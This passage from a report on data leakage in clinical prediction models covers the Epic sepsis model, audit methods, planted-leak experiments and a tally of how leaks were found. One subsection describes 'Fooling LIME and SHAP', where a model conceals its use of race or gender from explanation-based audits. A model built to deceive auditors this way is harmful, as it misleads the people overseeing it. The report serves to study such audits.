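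The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. An alert is most useful when doctors are slow to treat sepsis, but only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%) had both a score above the threshold and late antibiotics.

This study doesn't establish that data leakage caused the model's poor performance, although Urban and colleagues cite it as such a case. A low AUC at a new hospital shows a problem but doesn't identify its cause, and Epic had also defined sepsis differently, partly through billing codes. The strongest hint about timing comes from a secondary analysis in which Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began. The AUC rose to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported, but doctors may already have ordered tests and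 antibiotics by the time of those later scores.

Kamran and colleagues tested this possibility at the same university with 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The AUC of 0.62 mentioned earlier covers predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, including some made after doctors had begun to treat it. The AUC of 0.47, which is no better than chance, covers only predictions made before treatment. An ordinary external validation would have produced only the first figure, and the model would have seemed weak but of some use.

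Their method doesn't require access to the model's inputs, which is useful when a company keeps its model secret. Unlike attribution, though, it can't show which inputs reflected the doctors' suspicion. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model to rely less on antibiotic orders and had begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but not with a feature that reflects treatment, because the model would learn the same shortcut from local records.

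### Silent deployment

In a silent deployment, the model runs on live records but staff don't see its predictions. As with live monitoring, the auditor has to save the inputs as they stood at each prediction and wait for the outcomes. A model that depended only on the invented discharge code would have an AUC of 0.5 in this test.

The saved inputs allow a second check that doesn't need outcomes. A few weeks later, the auditor extracts the same patients' data again, using the method that built the training table, and compares the two versions column by column. The discharge code will be blank in the saved version and filled in for some patients in the new one. This comparison identifies the column directly, even if the code is too rare to have a noticeable effect on the AUC. A difference can also come from correcting an error, but a column that often changes after the prediction time is unsafe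 to train on either way.

Silent deployment can't expose every leak. The blood-pressure drugs and the answers to an autism questionnaire would be on record in live use too. For the questionnaire, tabulating the label against the score is a much quicker test. Silent deployment also wouldn't reveal treatment confounding. Patients with asthma would still receive prompt care, because nobody would be acting on the model's predictions, and their low predicted risk would appear correct.

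| Method | What it can detect | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking or shape functions | Influential leaked columns, if the reader knows their source; reversed effects such as that of asthma | Rare or weak leaks; contamination |
| Provenance review | Columns stored after the prediction time, however rare; inputs that define the label, if someone documented the rule | Contamination; treatment confounding; undocumented traces of how the data was assembled |
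| Tabulating the label against a feature | Labels computed from that feature | Leaks in columns nobody thought to tabulate |
| Static code analysis | Overlap, preprocessing and multi-test leakage | Any leak that depends on what a column means |
| Language-model review of code and logs | Contamination, with false alarms | Little evidence yet on clinical target leakage |
| Validation on later patients | Contamination; patterns that change over time | Leaks that staff record in the same way each year |
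| Validation at another hospital | Contamination; local identifiers and recording habits | Leaks common to both hospitals |
| Evaluation before treatment begins | Predictions that depend on doctors' suspicion | Which input is responsible; suspicion that left no record |
| Silent deployment | Columns that are blank or different in live use | Leaks already on record at the prediction time; treatment confounding |

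## Experiments with planted leaks

The cases described so far show which leaks people found, but not how many the same methods missed. Researchers can measure a detection rate only if they plant the leaks themselves. In the benchmark described earlier, Sharma planted flaws to measure how much they raised a model's score, not whether an auditor could find them.

### Leaked columns in relational databases

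In September 2026, Upendra, Dorais and colleagues at the software company SAP published *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, a direct test of whether attribution can find leaked columns. They planted leaks in relational databases, which store information in linked tables. A hospital, for example, might keep admissions in one table and bills in another, linked by admission number.

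The model in the experiment performs a new task without further training. It receives a support set of rows with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of other rows, called queries. It has two parts, both trained beforehand on other data. An encoder called Griffin turns each row and the rows linked to it into a list of 512 numbers, and a model called TabPFN makes predictions from these lists.

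The researchers planted up to 20 columns in the support sets of five yes/no tasks. Fourteen columns went into the target table, which holds the rows the model makes predictions about. Three went into a table one link away and three into a table two links away. Some columns copied the outcome exactly. Others contained errors, covered only half the rows, or replaced the outcome with a phrase or a meaningless code. One column gave the true outcome half the time and the opposite outcome otherwise. Because there were only two possible outcomes, this column carried no information about the true one, and failing to detect it was not a mistake. In separate runs, the researchers planted only three columns, all at the same distance from the target table.

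They then ranked every column by Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that moves a feature in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up how strongly the model's output responds at each step. The total is the feature's share of the prediction.

### A good ranking with an unreliable cutoff

The three leaks in the target table ranked high on all five tasks, with AUCs from 0.911 to 1.000. The AUC here is the probability that a random planted column ranks above a random original one.

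The researchers also set a cutoff for flagging columns automatically, based on the scores of similar columns from the same table. With 128 columns, the cutoff was about 3.4 standard deviations above the median. If the scores of legitimate columns followed a normal distribution, this rule would raise about one false alarm in every 20 runs. In the events database, it flagged 17 columns before anyone had planted a leak.

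| Database | Found, of 3 leaks in the target table | Precision | Recall with all 20 planted | Precision with all 20 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events (two tasks) | 3 on each task | 0.158 | 0.475 | 0.404 |
| Clinical trials (one task) | 2 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| Online advertising (two tasks) | 0 on each task | None flagged | 0 | None flagged |

The precision of 0.158 means that the cutoff flagged 16 legitimate columns along with the three leaks.

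The result for the advertising database may reflect the model more than the detector. The planted columns didn't change the model's score on either task. In the task about users' clicks, only 1.54% of the test cases were positive. A model that predicts "no" for everyone has an F1 of 2 × 0.9846/(1 + 0.9846) ≈ 0.992 for the negative cases and 0 for the positive ones, an average of 0.496. The tested model scored exactly 0.496, with or without the leaks, so it was probably making the same prediction for nearly everyone. Attribution is meant to find columns that influence a model, and the planted columns apparently had little influence.

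### Divided credit and distance between tables

In the clinical-trials database, the cutoff caught two of three leaks but only five of 20. Upendra and colleagues suggest that columns with similar information split the credit, as copies of a discharge code do under SHAP, so most of them stayed below the cutoff. The cutoff may have made this worse, because it flags scores that are unusual within a table, and a high score is less unusual when 14 of the table's columns are leaks. The researchers propose judging related columns as a group.

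Leaks farther from the target table were harder to find. One link away, the average AUC was 0.986 for clinical trials, 0.880 for events and 0.706 for advertising. Two links away, it fell to 0.430, 0.653 and 0.411. The values for clinical trials and advertising are below 0.5, the score expected from a random ranking.

One reason is that a column two links away holds an average. For example, the row for a medical condition contains the average outcome of all the trials linked to it. After rounding, this average matched a trial's own outcome only about 65% of the time. The model also samples only some of the linked rows and skips links dated at or after the prediction time. In several tasks from a larger follow-up experiment, this date rule kept the planted information from reaching the model at all.

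An ordinary tabular model has no such distance between the leak and the target table, because the modeler joins the tables before training. For example, a billing code copied into the admissions table becomes part of the target table. The results for target-table leaks are therefore the best guide to most clinical models.

### Why removing flagged columns sometimes hurt

The researchers also removed every flagged column and ran the model again. On one events task, the F1 was 0.722 without leaks and 0.470 with three leaks in the target table. Removing the flagged columns raised it only to 0.612, because most of them were legitimate and some were useful. The same procedure lowered the F1 from 0.722 to 0.622 on data without planted leaks, and from 0.728 to 0.489 when the leaks were two links away. Those leaks had not lowered the F1, and none of the 17 columns removed was a leak.

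In the clinical-trials task, three planted leaks lowered the F1 score from 0.500 to 0.435. The cutoff caught two of them, but removing those two left the score at 0.434. It missed the third, an exact numerical copy of the outcome, even though that column ranked sixth of 120. Removing all three using the answer key restored the original score. This supports the earlier advice to remove all suspected copies together.

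Upendra and colleagues recommend using the ranking to choose which columns to inspect more closely, and running a removal test on high-ranked columns that fall below the cutoff. Their results do not support deleting columns automatically.

### How far the results apply to a SHAP audit

The leaks lowered the model's scores because the support set contained them and the queries didn't. In most of the cases described earlier, the test data contained the leak too, so the score went up. Some of the drop may have come from the mismatch in columns rather than from leaked information. On the events task, each of the 14 target-table columns, including the coin toss, lowered the F1 when the researchers planted it alone.

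The detection results resemble a normal audit more closely, because the researchers computed the attributions on rows that contained the leaks. However, they explained a surrogate instead of the model that made the predictions, and a column can matter to one of these models and not to the other. The surrogate, a ridge classifier (a simple linear model) trained on Griffin's output, took much less computation to analyze than TabPFN.

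The experiment also didn't use SHAP, which the researchers thought would take too much computation, so it doesn't show whether SHAP would have ranked the leaks higher or lower. The planted columns were artificial, and the main experiment used a single random seed. One of the events tasks had only 246 queries, so small changes in its score mean little.

### Comparing attribution with simpler methods

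A companion paper by Upendra, Meyer and colleagues extends the experiment to 13 tasks and five versions of the model. It compares Integrated Gradients with two other ways of ranking columns. Mutual information measures how much information a column gives about the outcome, without using a prediction model. Leave-one-column-out applies the removal test to each column in turn. The table gives the average AUC for one version of the model.

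| Planted leaks | Integrated Gradients | Mutual information | Leave-one-column-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in the target table | 0.906 | 0.689 | 0.866 |
| Three one link away | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.374 |
| Three two links away | 0.282 | 0.585 | 0.413 |
| All 20 | 0.763 | 0.614 | 0.661 |

For leaks in the target table, leave-one-column-out had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than Integrated Gradients (0.676 against 0.596), but it needs a separate evaluation for every column.

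The low score for mutual information is surprising. All three target-table leaks determine the outcome exactly, so no column can have higher mutual information with it, and the three should have tied for first place. Perhaps the calculation handled text columns poorly, or columns with a different value in almost every row, such as ID numbers, also seemed to determine the outcome. In either case, the comparison probably understates how well a simple check of each column against the label can work.

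The companion paper also reports how many leaks an auditor would find by inspecting only the top five columns in the Integrated Gradients ranking. With three leaks in the target table, the top five included at least one leak in 88% of runs and contained 67% of the leaks on average. With all 20 planted, the figures were 94% and 23%. The 88% and 94% are consistent with 15 and 16 out of 17 runs, so they are imprecise. The top five included a leak in only 12% of runs when the leaks were one link away, and in none when they were two links away.

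Flagging the top 10% of columns caught 72% of the target-table leaks, but only 36% of the flagged columns were leaks. These figures are encouraging for the target table, and they favor a short manual inspection over an automatic cutoff.

The researchers also tested a sales database without planting a leak. The database has eight fields that a model might predict, and they let a model predicting one field see the other seven. This lowered the average F1 over four tasks from 0.362 to 0.293, mostly because of one task. Removing flagged columns left it at 0.294. These fields are closer to a natural leak than an artificial column is, but the test gives no detection rate because the researchers didn't establish which fields would be unavailable at prediction time.

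### Data scientists looking at flawed data

The top-five figures come from comparing the ranking with an answer key, but a real auditor also has to recognize a leaked column when it appears. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested how well people notice such flaws. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company census data from 1994 and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants explored a generalized additive model, and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The researchers had planted four flaws in the data.

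| Planted flaw | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of federal job | 1 of 11 |

Participants did better on two broader questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, and eight recognized that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

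Only the first planted flaw, the earlier example of badly filled-in blanks, is target leakage. Setting ages to 38 partly revealed high incomes, and nobody could make the same change for a new person whose income is unknown. The change produced a spike at 38 in the plots. Four of 11 is therefore a detection rate for a planted target leak, but a very uncertain one, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 69%.

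The conditions were fairly generous. The researchers asked every participant specifically about the relationship between age and income, a hint that an auditor with hundreds of columns doesn't get, and they counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing the flaw. But nobody had told the participants to look for leaks, and most of them didn't know the dataset. A hospital doctor who sees a blood-pressure drug ranked as the top feature in a hypertension model has much more relevant knowledge.

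One participant compared average ages and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" This check could not have exposed the leak, because the leak was in the data and both the test and the SHAP plot reflected the data correctly. The participant needed to ask where the value 38 came from.

In a follow-up survey, Kaur and colleagues showed 197 people who worked with machine learning either the normal plots or plots whose feature names had been rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged plots reduced people's confidence that the model was reasonable, and among people who saw them, GAM users were more skeptical than SHAP users. GAM users also read the plots more accurately. But few people in any group said they were suspicious, and the rearranged plots did not clearly change how ready they thought the model was for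 use. About two thirds of all participants rated it favorably.

This is some evidence that glass-box models are useful for auditing, although the two groups saw different models as well as different plots. Many users also understood little of the plots. For each of the three types of plot, no more than 6% could accurately explain what the score axis represented.

### Experience with SHAP

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they used SHAP to explore a model of who survived the *Titanic*. The researchers planted no leak, so the study can't provide a detection rate, but it does show how people react when a plot looks odd.

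Novices tended to accept the SHAP plots as true and build explanations around them. Experts were more skeptical, but several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly identified where the problems came from. Either reaction could cause an auditor to miss a leak. A novice might invent a reason why a discharge code predicts death, while an expert might dismiss the code's high rank as an artifact of SHAP. Experts also scored slightly lower than novices on questions about the data and model (74% versus 81%), apparently because they skimmed the plots.

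People may also infer more from an explanation than it shows. In the user study *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants tended to assume that the features in some explanations were the most important, although those explanations didn't show importance. An auditor could similarly assume that a feature in a SHAP plot was available at prediction time.

None of these studies tested a language model as the reader, and the GPT-4 test described earlier involved no planted leak.

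### Transparent models and unusual cases

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more often when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the weight the model gave to each feature.

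The planted problem was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd combination of rooms.

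The effect disappeared in the experiment where participants estimated all the prices before seeing the model. In the last experiment, it also largely disappeared for participants who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to leakage. The participants were judging single predictions, not auditing a model, and the flaw was a missing interaction between two features, not a leaked column. An auditor reading shape functions also studies the model for much longer. Still, the results offer some support for two steps in the audit described earlier. Writing down expectations before looking at the plots resembles making an estimate before seeing the model. Marking every column with an unknown recording time resembles the warning, because it directs attention to something the reader might overlook.

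### Models built to mislead SHAP

None of these experiments used a model designed to hide anything. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can build a model whose explanations conceal which features it uses. Both methods test a model on artificial rows, made by changing some of a real row's values, and these rows often look different from real ones. The model can therefore use a forbidden feature for real rows and a harmless one for rows that look artificial.

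The researchers demonstrated this on three datasets about crime and credit, with models that originally based every decision on race or gender. When the disguise relied on one harmless feature, it removed race or gender from first place in the SHAP ranking for 84% to 100% of the test rows. The disguised models agreed with the originals on only 75% to 91% of real rows. Later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) aims to defend against these attacks.

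The same trick could presumably hide a leaked column, but most leaks are accidental, so developers have no reason to disguise them. The attack targeted Kernel SHAP, which needs only the model's predictions on artificial rows. Path-dependent TreeSHAP works from the trees themselves, without creating artificial rows that could trigger the disguise, but the auditor needs access to the model file. An auditor who has the training table can also get around the disguise by fitting a new model to that table.

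## How often attribution made the discovery

No published study appears to have counted how people discover leaks. The survey by Kapoor and Narayanan records the types of leakage in each field, but not what first made anyone suspicious. The only evidence is researchers' accounts of their own discoveries. The tally below covers 25 such accounts, 16 of which concern target leakage. In one of those 16, a feature ranking was what first raised suspicion, but many discoveries are never published, so this is weak evidence of how useful attribution is.

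### What the largest list contains

The 294 affected papers in the published survey come from 22 earlier papers, most of them reviews. Princeton University's longer online version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had 41 entries from 30 fields by May 2024, covering 648 affected papers. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of them.

Most of the list concerns flaws that a feature ranking is unlikely to reveal, such as having no separate test set. Seven of the 41 entries mention illegitimate features, the category closest to target leakage. These seven cover 228 papers, but five of the entries also mention other flaws, so the number of papers with an illegitimate feature is unknown. Judging attribution against all 648 papers would be unfair, so the tally counts target leakage and contamination separately.

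### How the tally codes a case

Each investigation counts as one case, however many papers it covers, because a reviewer who reads 100 methods sections is using the same method of discovery each time. The papers may also not be independent. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, 60 of the 169 studies use the same 400-patient dataset or a copy of it. An investigation that found both kinds of flaw counts once, as target leakage.

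The coding records what first raised suspicion, who noticed, and what confirmed the flaw. The first clue can be any of the following.

| First clue | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Implausible score | Performance that seems too good for the problem |
| Feature ranking | A list or plot of influential features, such as a SHAP plot |
| Readable model | Rules, shape functions, or a tree extracted from a black box |
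| Code or replication | Reading the program or repeating the analysis |
| Documentation | A description of the inputs, the label or the methods, including the one in the paper itself |
| Data exploration | Looking through the data with few preconceptions |
| Failure in use | Poor results on live patients or at another site |

A case counts as a discovery by attribution only if a ranking or graph made someone suspect a leak, so a SHAP plot of a leak already known is excluded. Reviewers who check every paper against a list of questions may not suspect anything beforehand, so for their cases the tally records the material in which they found the flaw.

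The order of events comes from the discoverers' own accounts, and they may misremember or simplify it. Claudia Perlich, for example, has given two versions of how the KDD Cup team found the leak in the patient numbers. For that case, the tally uses the team's written report.

### Six entries on clinical and tabular prediction

The tally includes six entries from the online list, four from medicine and one each on civil war and batteries. The other 35 are uncoded because the list gives the type of flaw but not how anyone found it. Some of those 35 also concern clinical prediction, so the six are not a complete count.

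Only one of the six discoveries began with a feature ranking. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues noticed blood-pressure drugs near the top of the ranking in the hypertension paper's appendix.

Ren, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Issue of Data Imbalance on Low Birthweight Baby Outcomes Prediction*, found leaks by comparing the inputs of 12 earlier studies. Five used facts about the baby or the delivery, such as the baby's sex, the delivery method or the length of the pregnancy. The length of the pregnancy isn't available to a model meant to identify high-risk pregnancies early, and babies born early tend to be small. The baby's sex is a less convincing example, since ultrasound often shows it months before birth. Three of the five studies also contaminated their data by rebalancing it before splitting it.

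Kapoor and Narayanan investigated civil war prediction themselves. Of the 124 papers their search found, 12 focused on predicting civil war, used a train-test split, and shared complete code and data. They read the text and code of all 12 and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. One had used proxies for the outcome, and the other three had mishandled imputed values. With the errors corrected, the advantage disappeared in three papers and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth. According to the Princeton University page, none of these errors could have been caught by reading the papers alone, so this case is listed under "code" in the tally.

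Whether the battery case counts as leakage depends on what the model is for. *Selecting the appropriate features in battery lifetime predictions* (Geslin, van Vlijmen and colleagues, 2023) discusses models that predict how long lithium-ion batteries will last. In one public dataset, batteries went through different charging and discharging routines. Features that encode the routine raise accuracy because they predict the differences between routines. But a factory checking its products needs to tell apart batteries that have had identical treatment, and the same models do less well there. An abstract by Geslin and colleagues explains the problem but not what first raised suspicion, so this case has no code for its first clue.

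The remaining two entries concern contamination. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, noticed that many studies reported near-perfect prediction of preterm birth from electrical recordings of the uterus, although the problem is far from solved. Only 38 of the 300 recordings in the public database came from women who gave birth early. Eleven studies appeared to have created artificial cases from these 38 before splitting the data, which puts cases closely related to the test cases into the training set. The team re-implemented all 11 studies to confirm this.

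They also tested each feature by itself, and the best had AUCs of only about 0.6 to 0.7. A feature ranking might have offered a hint, because a near-perfect score is harder to explain when no single feature predicts much. It would not have been proof, since weak features can predict well together.

*Predicting non-muscle invasive bladder cancer outcomes using artificial intelligence* (Kwong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assessed 15 studies with a structured quality checklist. Three had trained and tested their models on the same patients. One of these reported 100% accuracy on 67 patients, but the reviewers found the flaw by using the checklist, not from the score.

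### Cases from 2025 and 2026

*When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) is a rare example of developers reporting a leak they caught before publication. Their models for predicting which engineering students would drop out had perfect F1 and AUC in every round of cross-validation. The researchers considered this virtually impossible in educational data, so they audited the inputs and found a graduation flag and a column showing whether the student was still enrolled. Without these columns, the F1 was about 0.94, which is still high, and the score alone can't show whether the audit found every leak.

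Reviewers found the leakage in catheter-infection models by asking when each model was supposed to run. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (Zhang, Jiang and Wu, 2026) examined 12 reports of models for use at admission or when staff insert the catheter. Ten relied on information that only became available later, most often the total time the catheter stayed in. In one study of stroke patients, the catheter stayed in for 21 days in those who developed an infection and 7 days in the others. A thirteenth report described a model that makes a new prediction every day, so it could legitimately use the number of catheter days so far.

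The kidney review likewise worked from the studies' reported designs, and it doesn't claim that every study with a suspicious design had a leak.

Several other investigations found contamination:

- van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, read the papers behind a meta-analysis of depression treatment. At least 20 brain-scan studies and 5 studies of clinical data appeared to have selected features using the test patients' outcomes. Excluding the suspect studies lowered the average diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of how well a test separates two groups, from about 12.6 to 7.5 for brain scans and from 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical data.
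- Miller, Portlock and colleagues (2025), in *Code Error in “Diagnostic Classification and Prognostic Prediction Using Common Genetic Variants”*, inspected the code of a model that predicted autism from genetic data with an AUC of 0.955. They repeated the analysis and concluded that the paper had overestimated its predictive ability by about 30%.
- *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* reviewed 44 studies and found that only two met all three of its standards for credible results. In one dataset, accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when no person's scans appeared in both training and test sets.
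- *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* describes a re-analysis of a since-retracted paper on suicidal thoughts in young people. The model had no predictive power once the researchers removed the leakage from feature selection.

The tally excludes one more review. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* notes that some models were nearly perfect on their training data but much worse in validation, and suggests overfitting or leakage. Overfitting seems the better explanation, because a leaked column would normally keep the validation score high too.

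### The tally

The table puts these cases together with those from earlier sections. An asterisk marks an entry from the online list.

| Case | First clue | Who noticed | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target leakage** | | | |
| Drugs in the hypertension model* | Feature ranking | Outside researchers | Medical knowledge |
| Delivery facts in low-birthweight models* | Documentation | Outside researchers | Timing of the features |
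| Outcome proxies in a civil-war model* | Code or replication | Outside researchers | Corrected re-analysis |
| Test routines in battery models* | Not coded | Researchers reanalyzing public data | Test on identically treated batteries |
| Graduation flag in the dropout model | Implausible score | Developers | Audit of the inputs |
| Catheter time in infection models | Documentation | Reviewers | Comparison with the prediction time |
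| Defining laboratory values in kidney models | Documentation | Reviewers | Not confirmed for each study |
| Discharge codes in MIMIC models | Documentation | Outside researchers | The database's own warning |
| Questionnaire answers in autism screening | Documentation | Outside researchers | Table of labels against scores |
| Heart diagnoses in the heart-attack survey | Documentation | Developers | Judgment about each feature |
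| Patient numbers in the KDD Cup | Data exploration | Contestants | Same pattern in the test data |
| Deleted diagnoses in the INFORMS contest | Data exploration | Contestants | Knowledge of the deletions |
| Product names on customers' websites | Data exploration | Developers | Knowledge of the business |
| Missing purchases in the jewelry model | Not coded | Unclear | How the database was built |
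| Header bytes in the VPN classifier | Readable model | Outside researchers | Raw recordings and altered inputs |
| Labeling columns in the water data | Not coded | The dataset's creators | The labeling rule |
| **Contamination** | | | |
| Preterm birth* | Implausible score | Outside researchers | Re-implementation |
| Bladder cancer* | Documentation | Reviewers | Reported methods only |
| Depression treatment | Documentation | Outside researchers | Reported methods only |
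| Autism genetics | Code or replication | Outside researchers | Repeated analysis |
| Alzheimer's disease | Documentation | Reviewers | Comparison of two ways of splitting the data |
| Suicidal thoughts | Code or replication | Later researchers | Re-analysis |
| **Related flaws** | | | |
| Asthma in the pneumonia model | Readable model | Developers | Doctors' explanation |
| Age in the autism-screening data | Feature ranking | The auditors | Separate models for each group |
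| Treatment signals in the sepsis model | Failure in use | Outside researchers | Evaluation before treatment |

The counts by first clue are as follows.

| First clue | Target leakage | Contamination | Related flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Data exploration | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature ranking | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Readable model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Implausible score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Code or replication | 1 | 2 | 0 |
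| Failure in use | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not coded | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | 3 |

Attribution is credited with one case of target leakage, but that count could rise if two others were classified differently. The water data had both a near-perfect score and an odd SHAP ranking, and it isn't clear which was noticed first. If it was the ranking, attribution has two cases. Counting the tree that Trustee extracted from the VPN classifier as attribution would make three. Documentation would still have the most, with six, although its category is broad and includes the warning in the MIMIC documentation, a questionnaire's scoring rule and the methods sections of published papers.

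Attribution and glass-box models did better on the related flaws, providing the first clue in two of the three, though neither of those two was a target leak.

### Leaks that developers fix without reporting

Ghani and colleagues suggest that anyone who has worked on a real machine-learning problem has probably introduced leakage, and hopefully found and fixed it. Few papers mention such repairs. A developer who sees a discharge code at the top of a SHAP plot will usually delete the column, retrain the model and publish the new result.

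As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 models have a leak. Developers find 60 of the leaks using SHAP plots and fix them without reporting them. Outsiders later find 10 of the other 40 and publish them, nine from reading methods sections and one from a published attribution ranking. Attribution then made 61 of the 70 discoveries, but only one of the 10 in the published record.

Suppose the developers found the same 60 leaks by checking recording times instead. Only one of the 70 discoveries would then have come from attribution, but the published record would be the same. Nobody could therefore distinguish the two situations by coding published cases, however carefully.

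Published cases probably undercount attribution's successes more than those of some other methods, because developers who fix a leak without reporting it always have the model to inspect, while outsiders often don't. But developers can also notice implausible scores and ask colleagues how a column was produced. The dropout study is the only clear case here of developers describing a leak they caught after training a model and before publication, and their first clue was the score.

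### Leaks that authors publish without noticing

The tally also leaves out many failures, because a leak goes uncounted when researchers print the leaked feature at the top of a ranking and nobody objects.

In at least five of the catheter studies, a leaked predictor was the strongest in the model or the first split in a decision tree. In one, a stay of more than 30 days in neurological intensive care multiplied the odds of infection by 272, but the infection could have occurred at any time during that stay. (The coefficient printed beside the odds ratio, 5.067, would give about 159, so two digits may have been swapped.)

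Most of these models were logistic regressions, which are glass-box models, and many of the papers presented theirs as a chart for doctors to use. The leak was visible in the model, but the researchers may have accepted it because leaving a catheter in longer does raise the risk of infection.

Two of the five low-birthweight studies that Ren and colleagues criticized had also named a suspect feature among their main risk factors, the length of the pregnancy in one and the baby's sex in the other. In the kidney review, the few studies that explained their models often found creatinine and estimated kidney function important, and both help define the disease.

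The rankings correctly showed what the models used, so the fault for these failures lies more with the readers than with the rankings. The hypertension drugs would have been another such failure if the letter had never been published.

### Reviewers who have no model to examine

Outsiders made at least eight of the 16 discoveries of target leakage, and their methods were limited by what they could examine. Only one of the 15 bladder-cancer studies made its data and models public. Miller and colleagues found no link to the code in the autism paper and had to locate it in one researcher's online repository. A reviewer who has only a methods section can detect only the leakage it reveals, so the high count of discoveries made from documentation partly reflects what outsiders can access.

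Reading papers can also miss leaks. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage, based on how they reported handling their data, but notes that such ratings depend on how complete the reporting is. The civil-war errors would have passed such a review because they were not visible in the papers. Leaks found through documentation are therefore likely to be ones that researchers described openly without recognizing them as leaks.

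The tally may also be biased in the other direction, toward attribution. Several of the cases outside the online list are standard examples in the field, and a leak with a striking graph makes a better example than one found in a data dictionary.

### What the counts can support

In the hypertension case, a feature ranking exposed a leak that peer review had missed. In the six documentation cases, people found leaks without looking at a model's explanation. The tally can't show which method would find more leaks in the same set of models, and one in 16 is not an estimate of how often attribution works.

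Estimating how often attribution made the discovery would require a record of the leaks developers find in their own work. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions, in which researchers argue that their model has no leakage and justify every feature. They report that it would have detected the errors in all four civil-war papers, although they already knew the errors when they tested it. Journals could add a question about any leaks the researchers found and fixed, and what first made them suspicious. Even a few hundred answers would include discoveries that now go unreported, if developers were candid about their mistakes.
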